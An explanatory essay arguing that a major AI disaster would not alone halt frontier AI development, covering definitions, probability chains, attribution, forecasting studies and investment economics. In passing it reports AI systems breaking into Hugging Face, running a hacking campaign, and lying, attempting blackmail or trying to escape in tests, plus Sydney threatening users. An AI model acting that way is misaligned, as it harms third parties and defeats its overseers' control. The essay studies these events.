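# Would a major AI disaster halt AI development? The case that it would not

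## What does the claim say, and what would count as a halt?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. These systems write prose and computer code, answer questions and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision to reach a goal set by a user. A few companies build them. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with Chinese firms such as Moonshot. Each generation needs large data centres full of specialised chips, and a company usually starts on the next system while customers are still getting used to the last one.

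Many people expect that a bad enough accident would stop AI development. Such an accident is usually called a "Chernobyl moment", after the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine. In June 2026 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told the magazine WIRED that almost everyone in the field could agree that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". He did not elaborate, but Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, explained the fear that a disaster might stifle the technology as well as hurt people. Bai (2026), in *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*, interpreted the remark the same way, and added that Casper was speaking by video link to a conference in Beijing where American and Chinese researchers shared the worry.

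The heads of AI companies share this worry, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, which drew on reporting by The Economist. The same article included the boldest version of the prediction that a disaster would halt AI, from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. He told The Guardian that after the Hindenburg disaster the airship was "a dead technology from that point on", and he thought a similar moment was a real risk for AI.

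Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose neural network research underlies current AI systems, expects a disaster soon but predicts an effect far short of a halt. He told The Guardian in November 2026 that a Chernobyl-style AI disaster would come that year or the next, and that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention", as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*.

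The opposing claim is that a disaster would not by itself halt AI development. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that warning shots would change little, pointing to how little COVID-19 had done to restrict risky virus research. A common reply is that reactor construction in the United States dwindled after the accident at Three Mile Island. Which side is right depends on what counts as a "major disaster" and a "halt".

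### Disaster, warning shot, halt, pause

An AI disaster is an event widely seen as caused by AI that kills many people or does very large damage, but leaves governments and markets working. Hinton gives an example that fits this definition, an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes "a massive brownout". Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, an account of the interview, describes an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks the world could recover from either. A catastrophe that wrecked the chip factories and the governments would also stop AI development, because nobody could continue it, but the debate is not about that case.

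People must see AI as the cause, so an event cannot count as an AI disaster if the public never finds out whether AI was involved, however many people it kills. For example, in the first hours of the American war with Iran in 2026, US forces killed more than 160 people, dozens of them children, at an elementary school. The Pentagon was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude to select targets in that war, but Futurism noted that the military refused to say whether AI had helped to plan the strike.

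The term "warning shot" is broader and covers any event short of irreversible catastrophe that could persuade people that AI is dangerous, even if it kills no one. In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton likened the break-in to Three Mile Island, with the AI equivalent of Chernobyl still to come. A warning shot can occur without persuading anyone, but writers on the subject often assume that if one has occurred, it will persuade people.

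A halt is an enforced, lasting stop to building more capable AI systems in all the leading countries. People could still use existing systems. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, asked Soares whether the United States, China and the other major players could agree to a stop on this scale, which he called a "worldwide freeze". A slowdown is much less than a halt. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, he said progress would still seem fast.

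A pause is a temporary stop, by one company or many, after which the work resumes. Some proposals are hard to classify as a pause or a halt because they set a condition for resuming instead of a date. Hinton has called it "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understand how to live with them, in a remark to CNN quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. If governments enforced that condition everywhere, nobody could tell at the start whether the stop would be a pause or a halt. It would turn out to be a pause if researchers reached that understanding in two years, and a halt if they never did.

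The words "by itself" narrow the claim. Someone who holds it can accept that a disaster would do great harm to the industry, and that it might lead to a halt if governments had already drafted a treaty and worked out how to inspect data centres. They deny only that the disaster would be enough without such preparation. The claim is a forecast, not a judgement about whether a halt would be desirable. It matters most to people who want a halt, because if it is correct, they would be unwise to wait for a disaster to bring one about.

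### Five outcomes that people confuse

Flash.gr's *Σήμα κινδύνου από κορυφαίους ερευνητές για καταστροφές επιπέδου Τσέρνομπιλ*, a Greek news article on the fears voiced in Beijing, describes an AI Chernobyl leading to a sharp brake on development, heavy regulation and general distrust. A society could easily get the regulation and distrust without the brake. Hinton, for instance, wants an independent authority like the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would have to give it good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing the model. That would be a large change, but drug companies regulated by the FDA still bring out new drugs every year.

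At least five outcomes need separating.

| Outcome | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work on more capable systems in all the leading countries, with enforcement and no planned restart | Use of existing systems |
| Pause | The same work, at one company or many, for a time | Everything, once the pause ends |
| Exit by one company | That company's work | Its rivals' work, perhaps with its staff and chips |
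| New safety rules | Releases and uses that break the rules | Development within the rules |
| Redirection of effort | Some projects | Total spending and research, now aimed partly elsewhere |

An invented accident shows how they can differ. Suppose that in January 2029 an electricity company in the American Midwest lets an AI agent, built by a firm called Corvane, manage repairs to its control software. During a cold spell the agent misreads a fault and disconnects a string of substations. The blackout lasts eight days and 3,000 people die, most of them from cold. Investigators publish the agent's logs within a week, so nobody seriously doubts the cause.

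Four American companies then suspend training of their largest models and resume ten weeks later. Corvane loses its customers and insurance and closes. A competitor hires most of its engineers and buys its chips. Congress bans AI agents from operating grid equipment without a licence and human approval. The surviving companies move several hundred researchers from new products to monitoring and security, and the government pays for AI tools to detect faults in the grid. By the summer of 2030, companies in the United States and China are training systems more capable than the one that failed.

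The blackout did not by itself produce a halt, so the claim holds. The claim would fail if "halt" were replaced with any of the other four outcomes, because the blackout produced all of them: a pause, the exit of a company, new rules and a redirection of effort. If one person had predicted in 2028 that a disaster would change everything, and another that development would carry on, both would be right. The first could point to the law, the bankruptcy and the ten weeks of idle machines, and the second to the new training runs.

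Real measures can also be mistaken for a halt. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* recorded that in July 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, ordered a one-year moratorium on the construction of new data centres above 50 megawatts. The order leaves companies free to train models in the data centres they already have or to build new ones in neighbouring states. Local opposition of this kind is widespread. Tom's Guide cited a tally of 37 successful measures to restrict data-centre development and only one to allow more. These measures show real political appetite for restraint, and enough of them could make frontier AI slower and more expensive to build, but none forbids anyone to build a more capable system.

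Redirection can even increase the amount of AI work. Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whom Bai quoted, expects AI to help hackers in the short run but strengthen computer defences in the long run. On that view, the sensible response to an AI-driven cyberattack is to quickly build better AI for the defenders.

### From a disaster to a halt

A disaster would lead to a halt only if six conditions were met: people blame AI, they conclude that development should stop, a workable measure exists, governments adopt it, rivals accept it, and it lasts.

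An AI disaster is by definition an event that people see as caused by AI, but that does not establish the first link, because people can still blame someone else for it. After the Midwest blackout, many people could accept that the agent cut the power and still blame the electricity company that gave it the controls. After an attack, they could blame the attacker, especially if it was a foreign government. The second link is even harder to establish, because a person who does blame AI may want it off the grid, or want someone in prison, without wanting researchers everywhere to stop.

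A workable measure has to define what is forbidden in terms that officials can check. A ban on "dangerous AI" gives inspectors nothing to measure. A cap on the computing power used to train one system is more promising, provided that inspectors can get into the data centres. Governments then have to adopt the measure, and whether they do will depend heavily on officials' attitudes when the disaster comes. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, vowed in early 2026 to "accelerate like hell". Hinton, asked in effect who would respond to the Chernobyl-like AI disaster he had described, specified "world leaders other than Trump".

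The evidence is mixed on whether rivals would accept a halt. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, so the two powers may cooperate even where formal regulation is out of reach. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, called in July for measures to prevent AI risks. Yet people in China may often see warnings of an AI apocalypse as a Western preoccupation or a ploy to hold back Chinese technology, according to ZN.ua's *Чому Китай скептично ставиться до попереджень про ризик втрати контролю над ШІ*, which relied on the New York Times. Casper reminded his Beijing audience that the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to contain nuclear threats while both kept enlarging their arsenals. That precedent suggests rivals might agree on joint safety rules without halting development.

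Finally, the measure has to last. It has to survive changes of government, fading memories of the disaster, and cheaper chips, which would let more people each year afford a forbidden training run.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six links has a 60 per cent chance of holding. Every link is then more likely than not. The chance that all six hold is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047,

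a little under 5 per cent, or about one disaster in 21. Much of the intuitive pull of the claim comes from arithmetic like this: a halt needs everything to go one way, and development continues if a single link breaks.

The arithmetic is correct only if the links are independent, and they are not. A disaster horrifying enough to make people blame AI would also make them readier to demand a stop, make governments readier to act and frighten the rivals. Suppose a quarter of disasters are this severe and each link holds 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are milder and each link holds half the time. The average for each link is still 60 per cent, but the chance of a halt is now 53 per cent after a severe disaster and 1.6 per cent after a milder one. The overall chance is about 14 per cent, three times the earlier figure, and more than nine in ten halts follow severe disasters. So two people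 who agree about the typical accident can still disagree sharply about the overall chance of a halt, because they have different views of the worst accidents.

Dependence between links can also lower the total. If one country stopped after a disaster on its own soil, a rival might take the opportunity to press ahead, so success at the fourth link would make success at the fifth less likely. The total for any such chain also depends on how many links its author chooses. Splitting "governments adopt it" into a committee stage, a vote and a signature, each with its own discount, would lower the total without any new evidence. A halt could also come about outside the chain. Leaders could act ahead of public opinion, or the combined effect of two disasters could bring about a halt, though the first would then not have caused it by itself.

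People who think the chain would break give three kinds of reason. The commercial reason is that companies and investors have already spent money, are earning revenue and expect profits, all of which encourage them to continue. These incentives are strong enough that investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion in its November 2026 stock market offering despite Amodei's dire warnings, a contrast Kennedy (2026) drew in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. The strategic reason is the fear that a rival company or state will get ahead. That fear rose in July when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and Axios declared America's lead erased, though Transformer thought the alarm overdone. The institutional reason is that regulators, courts, legislatures and inquiries tend to respond to an accident by looking for the particular fault and ordering its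 repair.

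## Would people blame AI, and would blame become a demand to stop?

For a disaster to halt AI development, the public would first have to blame AI and then conclude that development should stop. In 2026, writers who favour an immediate halt tried to work out which kinds of disaster would lead people to do both, and thought it quite plausible that none ever will. They proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The table applies these criteria to two of their cases, a pandemic that someone makes with AI's help and an AI-aided cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

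| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Plausible | Plausible; hackers have done it without AI |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Yes | Doubtful |
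| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause, rightly or wrongly | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Backlash | People turn against AI development instead of wanting more of it | Weak | Weak |
| Response availability | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

Attribution and backlash correspond to the first two links of the chain. A disaster need not score well on every criterion to halt AI development, since a very large one could be horrifying enough to make up for being less surprising. But it could not halt development without backlash, and both cases look weak on that point.

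### A pandemic made with AI's help

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, and it kills millions of people. To blame AI, people would first need to know where the pathogen came from, and epidemiologists often cannot tell them. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 and have not settled where the 1918 influenza began. The pathogen might carry no sign of whether someone made it. Even if investigators traced the outbreak to one person, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference. The usual methods of epidemiology are little help with that, and the pathogen might carry no sign of whether its maker had consulted a chatbot.

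However, many people use AI through hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, so the developer may have a record of what they asked. A transcript of someone asking for help with the pathogen that caused the outbreak would be strong evidence.

The record may not exist, though. Companies are likely to keep an old conversation only if their filters flagged it as dangerous, and a filter that failed to block the misuse may also have failed to flag it. A company that did find the transcript might prefer to hide it. The culprit could split the work between several accounts and models so that no single conversation looked alarming, or avoid closely monitored models by downloading an open one. Records are therefore most useful against a careless culprit, who is also the least likely to cause a pandemic.

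Even if the transcript came out and everyone accepted it, people could still want more AI. Researchers would probably be using AI to respond to the outbreak, and officials could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A government that had just lost a million citizens to a virus would find it awkward to shut down tools that might help with the next one. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while AI companies carried on at much the same pace, which is why the case does poorly on timeliness.

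Disputes about the cause can be political rather than scientific. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the worry that political groups now live in different realities, with algorithms choosing the news each group sees. People in one group might never see the transcript, or might see it only alongside a claim that it was forged.

Even a complete record of what an AI system did may not explain why it did it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Nate Soares compare AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify probable causes of the fire, down to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. When an AI model misbehaves, its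 developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. A company's lawyers can then argue that a customer's instructions were to blame.

### An attack on critical infrastructure

AI's role is easier to identify after a cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its coding agent, Claude Code, had carried out most of a hacking campaign autonomously. Attackers also used AI agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and they produced code so fast that it was clear a machine was writing it.

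An attack can also make a strong impression without doing much physical damage. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol to the south-eastern United States. They did not touch the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The 2015 hack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but few people outside the security community remember it, because power returned within hours.

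Experts have warned about such attacks for years, and films have shown them for even longer. The cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 gave nobody a reason to change their view of the world, whether or not the attackers had used AI. An AI-aided attack would surprise people only if it were unusually severe or the AI were unusually capable.

A backlash is even less likely if people see AI as the remedy. After disclosing the 2025 campaign, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that can carry out such attacks, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. That answer suits a company that sells Claude, but it may be true. Defenders who get a new model early can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. If that works, a frightened public has a reason to buy more AI. If attacks keep getting through, people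 may stop seeing AI as the remedy, and a demand to stop its development becomes much more likely. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

An attack by a hostile state would probably be part of a larger crisis, and people would direct most of their anger at the state. Even armed robots, which seem the most likely machines to frighten people, can make AI more popular. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing Ukrainian casualties by up to 30 per cent. People who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers may well want their own army to have robots too.

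If an AI agent causes a disaster while doing its ordinary job, people can't blame a terrorist or foreign government, as they could after an attack. They can blame the company, which has a chief executive and a set of logs and is a much easier target than a virus. This weakens comparisons between AI and COVID-19.

However, the clearer it is that one company caused a disaster, the more likely people are to blame it and, quite possibly, the less likely they are to demand that all AI development stop. People who blamed Corvane for the imagined Midwest blackout could consider its competitors innocent and reasonably ask for only Corvane to close. To demand that every company stop, they would have to blame something the companies have in common, such as their inability to predict what their systems will do.

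### Getting used to it

Both cases assume a single large event. Harm could also increase gradually, with each step only slightly worse than the last. Tear gas delivered by drones caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024, but no lasting response followed. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of 2026, and journalists mostly cover such missions as defence industry news. Someone shown all this in 2015 might have been appalled, but the public saw it happen gradually.

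Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks the problem is more basic than habit. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argues that a warning shot is something people infer, not something they observe. He uses the term more narrowly than most, for an event in which nothing bad happened that time. Two people can watch the same near miss without misreading the facts, and one will think disaster was close while the other will think the absence of harm proves the danger was exaggerated. A person who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot has therefore committed to very little, because they still decide which events count.

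Gwern's main example is Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Since it could do neither, people found it funny and made memes about it. Early signs of danger will often look like this, because a system too weak to do harm looks incompetent when it tries. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because they know nearly all children grow out of it, but nobody knows whether AI will.

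Investigators of industrial accidents use the term "normalization of deviance" for a related pattern, in which workers break a safety rule, nothing happens, and they take this as evidence that the rule was unnecessary. After a plant explodes, investigators find many warnings that everyone had learned to ignore.

This argument is strongest for near misses. Nobody could dismiss an AI disaster as a minor bug, but people would still have to decide what it was evidence of. They could treat the deaths in the Midwest blackout as evidence against AI in general, or only against letting software disconnect substations without human approval.

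In principle, politicians and military leaders could remedy this circularity by saying in advance which events would persuade them and what they would then do. If a senator had said in 2027 that an AI system copying itself out of a company's computers would justify a stop, she would find it harder to dismiss such an event as a minor bug in 2029, because her opponents could quote her.

### Disasters from weak systems

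Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different reason to doubt that disasters would count against AI. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people may not treat it as evidence about stronger ones.

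They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution is a smarter model.

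Such excuses would sometimes be correct. An agent that misreads a fault in the grid might be safer if it were more capable, as a better driver has fewer crashes. A weak system's failure is mostly evidence about the risks of incompetent AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what capable AI would do. They also don't expect the danger to grow in visible proportion to ability, and they point out that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

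I would be too quick, though, to conclude that a weak system's failure has no bearing on stronger ones.

A disaster is also evidence about the people who built the system. If a company promised that its agent was safe and was wrong, people have reason to doubt its promises about the next one.

Public reactions do not always follow the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use a minor AI catastrophe in the same way to ban superintelligence. On this account, whether people in government already want the ban when the disaster comes matters more than whether the system that caused it was close to superintelligence.

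As evidence that people shrug off warnings, the two authors cite laboratory tests in which AI models lied, attempted blackmail or tried to escape. When they wrote in August 2025, sceptics could still object that such behaviour appeared only in contrived tests. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakened that objection because the victim was a real company.

### How far would sceptics move?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* provides the most direct evidence on what would change people's minds. It describes an experiment that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worriers. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worriers were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

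The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and in video calls, and summarised one another's views. They also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

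Argument changed the estimates of sceptics and worriers very little. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent and the median worrier's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, although each side could summarise the other's case well.

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic's estimate was 1 per cent if that happened, and 1.3 per cent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events.

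Simple arithmetic did not force the sceptics to give such low answers. Someone who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the chance of the METR finding at 1 per cent, can consistently say that the finding would raise their estimate as high as

0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.10,

or 10 per cent. The sceptics' medians for those two chances were exactly these, yet the median answer was a tenth of what consistency allowed. They could have said that the finding would alarm them much more, and they did not.

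The sceptics were asked about existential catastrophe, not policy, so their low estimates don't show that they would be indifferent to mass death. A person can be nearly certain that AI will not kill everyone and still want to stop it after it has killed 10,000. One sceptic said that even a 1 per cent risk was high. Another expected the METR finding to make people work harder on safety, which would be a reason to keep the estimate low. When the worriers had an hour or so to consider the deadly events, their median estimate was 17 per cent, lower than the 25 per cent they started with, which suggests they may have expected the deaths to provoke a serious response. But in a ten-minute version of the question they had said 37 per cent, and the sceptics 0.32 per cent, so these figures are too unstable to rely on much.

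The experiment more firmly supports the worry that bad news may fail to persuade people because of who delivers it. Seven of nine sceptics said it would make no difference to them if prominent alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether other superforecasters became more worried. After a disaster, an inquiry led by people already known for fearing AI might persuade hardly anyone who did not fear it before.

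But these sceptics were unusual, because the researchers chose them for their low estimates and the median sceptic then spent 80 hours on the project. Most voters and legislators have never estimated the risk. They may be open to changing their minds but not paying attention, and an accident can get their attention when an argument cannot. Attention can also shift without a disaster. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates during the project, three attributed the change to the new interest that policymakers and the public took in AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60 per cent to 30 per cent.

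*Preparing for a warning shot* makes a similar case about governments. Officials find it much easier to justify a response to something that has already gone wrong than rules against an abstract danger. After an accident, measures that now look politically impossible, including pauses, may become open to discussion, but that is some way short of a demand to stop. The participants of 2023 also forecast the chance of an enforced international agreement, by 2030, to pause AI research for at least six months. The median worrier put it at 5 per cent and the median sceptic at 3 per cent, though they were not asked to assume that a deadly accident had happened first.

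## Why would companies and investors keep spending?

If a government tried to stop AI development after a disaster, companies would have several reasons to carry on: half-built data centres, paying customers, multi-year contracts and shareholders who expect growth. The disaster would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

### Money already spent

Sunk cost is money that a company has already spent and cannot recover. It makes half-finished projects hard to cancel.

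Suppose a company has spent 100 on a data centre and needs another 20 to finish it. It expected the data centre to bring in 180 over its life, after running costs. Then an AI accident kills several hundred people, customers cancel their contracts, and the company cuts its forecast to 108. Such a project would no longer be worth starting, because it would cost 120 and bring in 108. But the company is still better off finishing this one, because spending the remaining 20 brings in 108. It would lose 12 on the whole project, compared with 100 if it abandoned the data centre.

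Companies would no longer start data centres like this one if expected revenue fell by a third, from 180 to 120, but they would abandon one at this stage only if it fell by 89 per cent, to 20. After a moderately severe accident, they would therefore finish the data centres they had begun and start few new ones.

The company in the example ignores the 100 it has already spent and compares only what it can still change. This is not the "sunk cost fallacy", in which people keep spending because they can't bear to have wasted what they already spent. Managers who do commit the fallacy, or who don't want to admit a mistake, have an extra reason to continue.

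Bankruptcy would not necessarily take the data centre out of use either. If the owner failed and its lenders sold the site for 40, the buyer would spend another 20 to finish it and could expect 108 back on a total of 60. The chips would still run, although the first owner's shareholders would have lost heavily.

However, the argument is much stronger for existing capacity than for growth. AI chips lose much of their commercial value within a few years, as faster ones come out, and each new generation of models needs fresh money. It makes sense for the company to spend 20 to finish its data centre, but it would also make sense for it to refuse to spend 120 on the next one. Unless its confidence recovered, it would be left with ageing machines by the early 2030s.

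The owner of a finished data centre can use it to run existing models for customers instead of training new ones, and a halt to AI development would allow this. The money already spent therefore gives the owner a strong reason to fight a ban on using AI, but a weaker reason to fight a ban on building more capable AI. The owner might even gain from a ban on building, because no competitor could release a better model that made the existing ones worthless.

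### Revenue and promises

AI companies often report their sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Investors had believed it was $70 billion, partly because they applied Anthropic's way of counting to OpenAI. Anthropic reported a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July.

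Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, allows a rough check on its annual revenue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) puts revenue for the first six months at $16.3 billion. That leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

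Headlines about the prospectus paired that half-year revenue with a net loss of $80.7 billion, as in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Most of the loss was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly than before. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million for the half-year. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters shown in the prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

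Frontier AI is now a business with customers who would object if it closed. Financial Express reported that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year. But a halt to development would leave them with the tools they already use.

Anthropic's promises to its suppliers create more pressure to keep building. It has committed $900.9 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That total equals more than 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal, and the obvious way to increase revenue is to sell better models. Unlike sunk cost, the contracts therefore give Anthropic a reason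 to resist a ban on new models in particular. It could try to renegotiate them after a disaster, but its suppliers have made their own spending plans.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that four companies planned for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, and most of the new money goes into data centres and the chips inside them. The total barely changed between July and October, although in that time AI agents broke into other companies' systems and OpenAI paused some of its training. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, but that was because a supplier was late with capacity.

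### Why a government would hesitate

A government that stops companies from spending on this scale also stops part of its country's growth. In September 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of that year. This category, which is broader than AI, made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow faster, making up for perhaps half of the lost growth.

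A cruder calculation for 2026 suggests a similar scale. The four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on their accounts. The increase of $239 billion is roughly 1 per cent of US output over nine months, and the US economy usually grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year. The true contribution to growth is smaller, because the companies also build abroad and statisticians subtract imported chips when they measure national output.

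Share prices also depend on AI. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, estimated in 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75 per cent of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many Americans have pensions invested in that index. A president who announced a halt could expect those pensions to lose value the same day, and lay-offs to follow at building sites, chip firms and electrical suppliers. The disaster might already have damaged the economy, which officials would then be trying to support.

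Governments do sometimes accept losses like these. In the spring of 2020 many of them closed shops, schools and borders to slow the spread of COVID-19, and their economies shrank far more than they probably would under an AI halt. Governments acted because people were dying every day and the closures seemed likely to save lives within weeks. They also expected to reopen. A halt to AI development would be lasting, and it would protect people mostly from systems that did not exist yet, so a finance minister could argue against it much more easily. Economic dependence makes a halt expensive, and officials would probably accept the losses only if they thought the next disaster was close.

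### What investors do after an accident

A disaster might halt AI development without government action if it frightened investors enough. Economists measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then compare the shares' actual movement after the event with the movement they would have predicted. The difference, called the "abnormal return", is their estimate of the event's effect on the shares.

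Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, applied this method to explosions at chemical plants and refineries. They searched more than 10,000 news sources for the years 1990 to 2005 and found about 200 explosions. After excluding the two-thirds that did not involve a company with traded shares, they kept 64 explosions at 38 companies. More than half of these killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic chemicals.

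On average, the responsible company lost 1.3 per cent of its value over two days, or about $306 million. Shares rise and fall by that much for no obvious reason, and only ten of the 64 explosions caused a fall clearly larger than the company's usual share price movements.

Several things made the fall larger. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million over the first three days. A toxic release was associated with a further loss of about $1 billion, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $190 million to $1.8 billion. Six months later, the companies that had released toxic chemicals were down another 12 per cent. Companies that had had earlier accidents also lost more, perhaps because investors had attributed the first few to bad luck. Large companies lost less in percentage terms than small ones.

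Even the worst accidents in the sample did limited damage to the market value of the companies involved. An explosion at a BP refinery in Texas in 2005 killed 15 workers, and one at a chemical plant in Toulouse in 2001 killed 30 people and injured 2,500. Each company lost about 3 per cent of its value in the first days after the explosion.

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna's results hold for accidents of roughly the size they studied, so an AI disaster would not necessarily cost its maker 3 per cent too. The average explosion killed or seriously injured 2.6 people, whereas the imagined Midwest blackout killed 3,000. At $164 million for each death, the company responsible for the blackout would lose $492 billion, which sounds possible for a very large company. But they also ran the calculation in percentages, and found that each casualty cost 0.21 per cent of the company's value. At that rate,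 3,000 deaths would cost the company 630 per cent of its value, which is impossible because a company can't lose more than 100 per cent.

The evidence on larger disasters consists only of single cases, which Capelle-Blancard and Laguna collected from other economists. Union Carbide lost 27 per cent of its value in the month after gas from its plant at Bhopal, in India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Exxon lost about 9 per cent in the three weeks after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989.

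Those losses fell on the company responsible, but a halt would depend on investors abandoning the whole industry. The accident at Three Mile Island is a better guide to whether they would. Over the following 30 trading days, shares in electricity companies with large nuclear holdings lost about 7 per cent on average, while shares in those with no nuclear plants lost 1 per cent. Shares in the plant's owner lost 45 per cent over March and April 1979. So investors marked down blameless companies for owning nuclear plants, but by far less than they marked down the company that had the accident.

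The evidence on AI accidents is thinner, and it comes mostly from companies that use AI rather than build it. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value, small firms more than large ones, and failures in later years did more damage than earlier ones. Inaccurate systems cost their owners more than unsafe ones did, which suggests that investors were thinking about whether the product worked. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21 per cent at five American firms, but a single very bad case could produce that average. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. If a competitor's AI failure barely affects other banks' share prices, those banks have little reason to stop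 buying AI.

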